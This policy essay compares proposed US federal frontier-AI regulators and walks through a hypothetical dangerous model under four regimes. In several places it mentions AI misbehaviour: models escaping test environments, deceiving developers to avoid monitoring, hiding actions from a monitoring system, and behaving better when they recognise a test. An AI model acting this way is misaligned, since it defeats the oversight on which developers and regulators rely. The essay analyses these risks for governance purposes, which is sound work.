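The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals for a Commerce Department regulator. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

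The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments".

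The table compares these proposals with ARI's blueprint. It draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, where marked, on the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest companies (July text) | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
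| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later |
| Who sets the standard | The developer, because there are no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, by granting or refusing approval | The government | The government |
| When the checks happen | Every year, with a published report at each release (July text) | Before release | Before internal use and before release | Throughout development and use |
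| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | Senior officials, subject to prompt court review |

#### FRONTIER

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would decide what a developer's safety framework must cover and license private verifiers to judge whether the framework was adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would lose nearly 4% of its revenue for as long as a violation lasted, which is much harder to ignore than California's single payment of up to $1 million.

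The July text also defines a reportable incident more broadly than the state laws do. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody is killed or injured, so a developer would struggle to argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face wasn't reportable. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, omitted cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. The sponsors restored those cases in the July text.

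The bill's test for acceptable risk could let developers skip worthwhile precautions. A developer's precautions would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. On a plain reading, the model would pass even if the developer refused to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would halve the risk, cutting the expected loss by $5 billion. A better rule would also require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

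Private verifiers would apply this test only to companies that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A start-up that had spent $12 billion but earned only $4 billion would be exempt, although its model could be just as dangerous. The start-up would still need a yearly audit, but the auditor would check only whether it had followed its own framework.

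*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text would let the Under Secretary raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The regulator therefore could not have covered the many Claude models below 10^26 operations without going back to Congress. ARI starts from the same threshold but would let the regulator adjust it and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

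#### MONITOR

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would make the Trump administration's current practice official. With a law, every developer would at least know that it needed approval. But checks before release do nothing about a model that escapes while the developer is still using it internally.

#### SAFE

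Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act draft the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also give legal powers to CAISI, whose testing is now voluntary. By contrast, the British MPs who proposed a regulator in November wanted to keep the regulator separate from UK AISI. CAISI could require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the resources it puts into development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill in this group directly addresses the pace of development.

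#### Who should do the testing?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers, while the SAFE draft relies on the government. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Verifiers could probably also hire faster than a federal agency.

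But a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. The July text of FRONTIER tries to counter this by taking away a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer didn't carry out. This would encourage verifiers to look hard for problems, but they could also protect themselves by recommending every precaution they could think of.

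In its criticism of the July bill, ARI warned that a market of verifiers would take years to develop. Its own plan has the government do all the examinations at first. Once there were enough qualified verifiers, a company would face one examination by the government and one by a verifier it chose. Later, the government could assign a second verifier in place of most of its own examinations. Government staff would always do some of the work, partly so they could tell whether the verifiers were doing theirs properly. Starting with government examinations seems better, because officials who had never examined a frontier developer would be poor judges of who was qualified to do so.

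#### State laws and starting dates

None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a major change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules on three subjects, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. ARI objected that states would lose their powers immediately, years before the verifiers were ready to replace them. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to set a strong federal minimum and let states go further.

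ARI's blueprint would spare companies some duplicate rules, because a developer that met the federal requirements would automatically satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would force a review, but it would also give the industry a deadline for lobbying to abolish the agency.

FRONTIER's July text gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules and gave large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

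### Other designs for an agency

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a permanent, better-funded CAISI that would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but couldn't block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

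Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports stronger powers, including evaluators inside laboratories and government authority to block risky training. He would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would allow at most four to six such steps a year, but a developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements too small to trigger it.

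A month earlier, Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker proposal. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's leaked draft bill might have made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

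The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a commission. American regulatory commissions usually have several members, often from both parties, which makes their policies more stable but can slow their decisions in an emergency.

### One dangerous model under four regimes

On 1 March 2027, a developer's security staff discover that a new model can break into widely used server software. Engineers have been using it inside the company for three weeks, and the model has hidden some of its actions from the monitoring system. The company plans to release it on 15 March. A rival expects to release a similar model a week later.

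| | Voluntary | Disclosure law | FRONTIER-type law | Licensing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows by 5 March? | The developer and anyone it chooses to tell | State officials too, if the developer decides it must report | The federal regulator too | The licensing authority too, if applicants must report new dangers |
| Who decides whether internal use continues? | The developer | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, unless it receives an emergency order | The developer |
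| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, unless it receives an emergency order | The licensing authority |
| Who can stop the rival's release? | Officials, if an older law happens to fit | Officials, if an older law happens to fit | The Commerce Department, if it has evidence of imminent danger | The licensing authority |

#### Voluntary commitments

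The developer's safety framework probably calls for better safeguards before release. But the company's executives decide whether the model has crossed the framework's threshold, and they know that a delay could send customers to the rival. They might tell CAISI or an embedded evaluator about the problem, but they have less reason to warn the rival, whose model may have it too.

If federal officials found out, the Commerce Department could issue another export order, but that would be a poor way to stop American engineers from running a dangerous agent in their own office.

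#### A disclosure law

The reporting deadline may determine what officials can do. Under California's 15-day rule, the developer's report is due on 16 March, a day after the planned release. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so their officials should receive a report by 4 March. But the developer first has to conclude that the model's evasion showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company eager to release could persuade itself otherwise.

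Even a prompt report wouldn't let state officials delay the release. An attorney general could sue if the developer had broken its own framework, but a court might not act within 11 days. The rival would probably learn nothing, because the states keep incident reports confidential.

#### A FRONTIER-type law

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would report the incident to the Under Secretary. The regulator could then ask the rival whether its model behaved the same way, and would soon know more about the danger than either company. Both companies could still release their models unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

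An order covering both the developer and its rival would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being careful, because neither could take customers while the other fixed the problem. The Secretary would have good evidence about the developer's model but perhaps none about the rival's. If the order covered only the company that had reported, the rival would get the market to itself, and every developer would learn to report as little as possible. The regulator would therefore need the power to test the rival's model quickly, as well as read reports.

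#### Licensing

With licensing, neither company could release its model until the authority approved it. The developer couldn't gain by rushing its repairs, and it wouldn't lose customers to a rival that skipped them. But customers and defenders would have to wait for both models, even if the rival's was safe.

A release licence wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally, which is the more urgent problem. The agent could break into another company's systems that night. An emergency order is a weaker power overall, but it would be more useful on 1 March. The SAFE draft also covers internal use, but evaluators might have approved this model before anyone noticed its behaviour, so they would need the power to withdraw approval.

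If the rival were a Chinese company about to publish an open-weight model, none of the four regimes could stop it. The regulator might then do more good by giving software maintainers, hospitals and banks supervised access to the developer's model, so they could fix as many flaws as possible in the three weeks before the rival's release. This would be harder if the rules only let the regulator approve or refuse a general release.

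### What depends on staff, tests and timing

An agency would bring some benefits even if it were only moderately competent. Competing developers would have to follow the same rules, answer the agency's questions, and report dangerous incidents even if this hurt their reputations. The final decision on a dangerous model would rest with someone who had no financial stake in its release and had to give reasons that a court could review. An office with a handful of engineers could provide much of this.

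The harder functions need skilled people. LawAI reports that the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for 200 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for computing power. OpenAI suggests special hiring rules like those the government used for its semiconductor programme, so CAISI could recruit quickly and offer competitive pay.

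The effect of a staff shortage depends on how the law is written. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need evaluation, and each evaluation takes one team four weeks. A team can finish 13 a year, so the agency needs three teams to evaluate all 30, and more if companies release models at the same time. With only two teams, it would fall behind by four models a year. Licensing would delay those models until they were evaluated, while OpenAI's proposal would let developers release them without an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the evaluation requirement in OpenAI's plan is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

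Good staff also need valid tests. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and two are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and fails 10% of safe ones would fail about 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones a year. The agency would delay more than two safe models for every dangerous one it caught, and would still miss a dangerous model about once every two and a half years. Those delays might be well worth it if the danger was an epidemic, but the agency couldn't honestly say that a model was safe because it had passed. It also wouldn't know its error rates, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

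Poor tests limit some of an agency's powers more than others. An agency needs a reliable measure of catastrophic risk to decide which models deserve a licence or how fast a company's models may improve, but not to discover that an agent has broken into another company's computers or to make the developer switch it off. This favours starting with access, inspection, incident reports and emergency orders, and adding stronger powers as the tests improve.

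An agency's powers also have to take effect in time. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 March 2027, most of its measures wouldn't begin until September 2028, when AI models could be much more capable. The rules could take longer to write than Congress expects. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

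Some delay is reasonable, since the regulator has to hire evaluators and consult on its standards, and companies need time to comply. But under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary's power to stop a model takes effect well before most of the measures that would help the Secretary decide when to use it. For up to 18 months, officials could be in much the same position as in June 2026, when they had to judge Fable 5 within a day of a phone call from Amazon. Congress could reduce that risk by starting incident reports and inspections as soon as the law passed and leaving the detailed standards for later.

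## How could a safety regulator fail?

A safety regulator can approve something dangerous, or hold back something useful for little benefit. American regulators of aircraft, oil drilling, nuclear power and medicines have each made one or both of these mistakes. An AI agency would face similar pressures with less reliable tests. Politicians could also use its powers to punish a company they disliked.

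### Relying on the company's own experts

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work, because they know the designs best. When an international panel reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't find out. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive those officials.

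Better information might not have been enough. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019.

A regulator can drift towards serving the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a company for facts, and might want to work there one day, can start to see its risks the way the company does. Of the four precedents, this one most resembles frontier AI, where developers also know far more than officials. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would at least not be the developer's own employees, but they would still depend on developers for business.

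After the crashes, Congress restricted how much safety-critical work the FAA could delegate. For AI, ARI would let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate between companies and face limits on going to work for them, though rotation may force an examiner to leave just when they have learned how a company works.

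### Giving one agency conflicting jobs

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and enforced drilling safety. The agency brought in an average of more than $13 billion a year. Its Gulf of Mexico region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the agency had a built-in incentive to promote drilling.

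The Interior Department replaced the agency with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. An AI regulator wouldn't collect royalties, so its financial conflict would be weaker, but its political conflict could be just as strong. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American companies grow, and the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would all put the regulator there. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes "innovation" but not "safety".

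A separate safety agency would avoid the conflict, but it would have to build a testing team from nothing, while CAISI already has one. Congress could instead keep the regulator inside Commerce and give it a separate budget and a mandate limited to safety.

### Being too cautious

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975, but no new reactor went from application to operation under its supervision until 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one design for review. It applied at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023, by which time an AI model as old as the design would have been obsolete.

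Regulation was only part of the reason nuclear power stalled. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as engineering services and supervision. Some of that extra work came from safety rules and some from poor management. But the NRC's incentives did favour delay, because the public will blame an official who approves a reactor that melts down, while hardly anyone notices when a late reactor keeps a coal plant running.

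Drug regulation offers better evidence of the harm caused by delay. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of patients' lives. They estimated that drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most 56,000 years, so by their estimates faster approval saved at least two and a half years of life for every year lost.

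Deadlines can cause mistakes too. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

The record of drug regulation is a good argument for giving an AI agency enough reviewers and a time limit, but a poor guide to how much risk the agency should accept. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it. Suppose faster AI reviews saved 1,000 lives a year. If they also added one percentage point to the annual chance of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the expected deaths would cancel that benefit. If the epidemic killed 100 million, adding 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

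The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that the law might require the agency to consider costs and benefits when it writes rules. This would force officials to count the harm from delay. But for the worst risks, officials would have to multiply an enormous loss by an unknown probability, so lawyers could challenge almost any result.

### Weak tests and slow rules

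An agency's approval could do harm if customers and courts took it as proof of safety. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and models may behave better when they recognise a test. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If an agency approved only models without gaps, it would approve none, so it would have to decide which gaps to tolerate and admit that it was tolerating them.

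ARI argues that passing an examination should never protect a developer from being sued. Lorica also wants AI testers to learn from Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long history of finding out how products fail. Both ideas would help, but product testers know which failures to look for, such as a toaster catching fire, whereas nobody is sure what the early signs of a model escaping control would be.

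Writing rules is slow even when the science is settled. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 American regulations it studied had taken about four years on average. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so an AI agency couldn't safely rely on a broad reading of an old statute to address a new danger.

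Congress could write the law in broad terms so that it lasts, but broad terms can make it unclear what the law prohibits. Lorica asks what a ban on AI systems that improve themselves would prohibit. Would it cover a coding agent that speeds up a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result? If the law didn't settle this, developers wouldn't know what they were allowed to do until the agency or a court told them.

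### Too few people and too little money

The three best-known government bodies that examine frontier models differ greatly in size.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Can afford about 40 specialists | $10 million from Congress in 2026, or about $15 million with a loan |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including 71 in the two units closest to frontier models | €46.5 million at first |

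FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's funding from Congress hasn't changed in three years. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds the loan and estimates that each specialist costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million pays for about 40 people. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has already given it. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027.

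The AI Security Institute provides the British staff count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Only part of the EU's AI Office works on the most dangerous models. Its safety unit had just over 40 people in the spring of 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and regulation units should gain about 40 posts in 2027, bringing them to around 111. That is still well short of the 160 supervisory staff that one study, cited in Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), recommends by 2030. A developer can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for withholding information, according to Christoph, but someone first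 has to notice that the information is missing.

Money alone won't fill these posts. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Most UK AISI staff can earn up to £145,000, almost the same amount, and some turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, wants experts to come to government for "tours of duty". This would bring in recent knowledge of how laboratories work, but many examiners would have just left a developer or would expect to join one soon.

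Strict conflict-of-interest rules reduce that danger but make hiring harder. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was on course to be worth 225 times as much. An agency can't count on finding many people willing to give up gains that large.

### Models beyond the agency's reach

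A national agency can stop a company within its borders, but it can't recall an open-weight model and has little power over a developer abroad. UK AISI estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. So even if a regulator kept a dangerous American model off the market, anyone might be able to download a similar one in less than a year.

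That time is useful for repairing software or improving the screening of DNA orders, but not if the agency spends most of it deciding what to do. A long delay could even make matters worse by sending customers to foreign models with weaker safeguards.

A government has some influence over foreign developers because it can threaten to shut them out of its market, but people who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Enforcement can also strain diplomatic relations. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, notes that recent European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump.

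A regulator has the most control over an open-weight model before release. If the developer is within its jurisdiction, the regulator can require tests and delay publication. A regulator that could act only after release could do almost nothing to control such a model.

The existence of foreign models weakens the case for long approval periods, particularly for models whose abilities are about to become widely available. The case for inspecting American laboratories is just as strong, because a foreign model doesn't make an accident in California any less dangerous.

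### Who controls the agency?

Congress used to shield some regulators from political pressure by letting the president remove their leaders only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 because keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

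The commission was supposed to have five members from both parties. It now has two, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. The Court has treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception, and the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a separate ruling on the central bank the same day.

Sunstein would like an independent AI commission but thinks Congress probably can't create one now. He suggests a president could publicly promise to remove its members only for good cause, although no court would enforce the promise. Five members would bring more points of view than a single director, even if the president could fire them all.

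The ruling may not cover a body that "exercises no part of the executive power", so Congress could try giving secure terms to a panel that only investigated models and published its findings, while the Commerce Secretary issued the orders. The Secretary could ignore the panel, but would have to do so in public. Nobody knows yet whether the courts would accept this arrangement.

Presidential control does have an advantage, because voters can remove a president who runs an agency badly but not a commissioner who has grown too close to the industry. The recent treatment of CAISI shows the drawbacks. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. By November CAISI had stopped publishing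 them, and ABC News said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of that arrangement argue that it could bring CAISI more influence and money. It could also let officials hide an unwelcome result from the public. A law requiring the agency to publish its findings by a fixed date, except for details that would help an attacker, would make this harder. The ruling on removals doesn't prevent Congress from passing such a law.

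### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest warning about political misuse is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military itself and by its contractors in Pentagon work.

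In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation under one law unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

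A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and the Pentagon reasonably worried about relying on a company that might limit how its product worked in a war. But here the state used a security law against a developer that wanted tighter limits on its own model. A regulator that licensed models could make a similar demand with much greater force. The designation cost Anthropic defence business, whereas losing a licence could close its whole American operation.

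Congress could reduce this danger by listing the only grounds on which the agency may act and barring it from considering a company's public statements or contract disputes. It should also avoid calling every AI decision a matter of national security, since judges tend to defer to the government when it makes that argument. The danger would remain without a regulator. The Pentagon needed no AI law to act against Anthropic, and neither did the Commerce Department when it took two of the company's models offline in June.

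### Do large developers want rules to keep rivals out?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps new competitors out. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason.

The scope of current proposals is mostly evidence against the claim that large AI companies want regulation as a barrier to competitors. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act put their heaviest duties on companies with high revenue or spending, and ARI's plan would leave out developers that spend little on training. Large companies would therefore bear the compliance costs, and most challengers would be exempt.

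The accusation that a regulator would favour established developers is stronger once a challenger grows large enough to be regulated. Suppose compliance cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion, but 4% for one that had just passed the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. A licence would also add a delay, which a company with older models to sell can survive more easily than one waiting to launch its first.

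Open-weight developers have the most reason to worry about a safety regulator. If it required every developer to be able to shut down its model, companies that run their models on their own servers could easily comply, but companies that let people download their models could not. That rule may be right for a model that could help start an epidemic, but for less dangerous models it would leave the market to closed competitors.

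Established companies could also gain by helping to write the standards, because they could recommend their existing practices. But a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so its motives matter less than whether the rule reduces the danger. Licensing could exclude many more competitors than incident reporting, which seems unlikely to exclude anyone if it applies only to about five very rich developers.

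### What the safeguards cost

Each of the usual protections against a bad regulator also makes a good one slower or weaker.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Burdens on small firms and use of the agency for unrelated ends | The agency may have no power over a dangerous model that falls just below the threshold |
| Sunset clause | An agency that outlives its purpose | Experts may leave, and companies may stall, as the end date approaches |
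| Appeal to a court | Mistaken or vindictive orders | Officials spend time on litigation, and a judge may free a dangerous model |
| Published standards | Arbitrary decisions and favours for insiders | Changes take longer, and developers may train models to pass |
| Outside review | Capture and poor testing | Decisions take longer, and more people see secrets worth stealing |

A well-drafted law can reduce some of these problems. An agency can publish what a model must not be able to do while keeping the test questions secret. Under ARI's nine-year plan, the GAO would review each of the regulator's functions before the law expired, giving Congress some evidence for deciding whether to renew it.

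Appeals are harder to get right. Under ARI's plan, when the government asks a court to extend an emergency order, the order stays in force while the judges consider the request, but lapses if they don't rule within a fixed period. A short period could allow a dangerous model to be released because the court was slow, while a long one could let officials keep a competitor's product off the market for months on weak evidence.

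Companies should therefore get more protection when the agency uses a stronger power. A company needs few protections when the agency asks for a safety log, and the agency should be able to halt a model for three days before anyone has written a standard for the danger. But if the agency refuses a licence for six months, the company should get a published standard, written reasons and a quick appeal, even though these take time.
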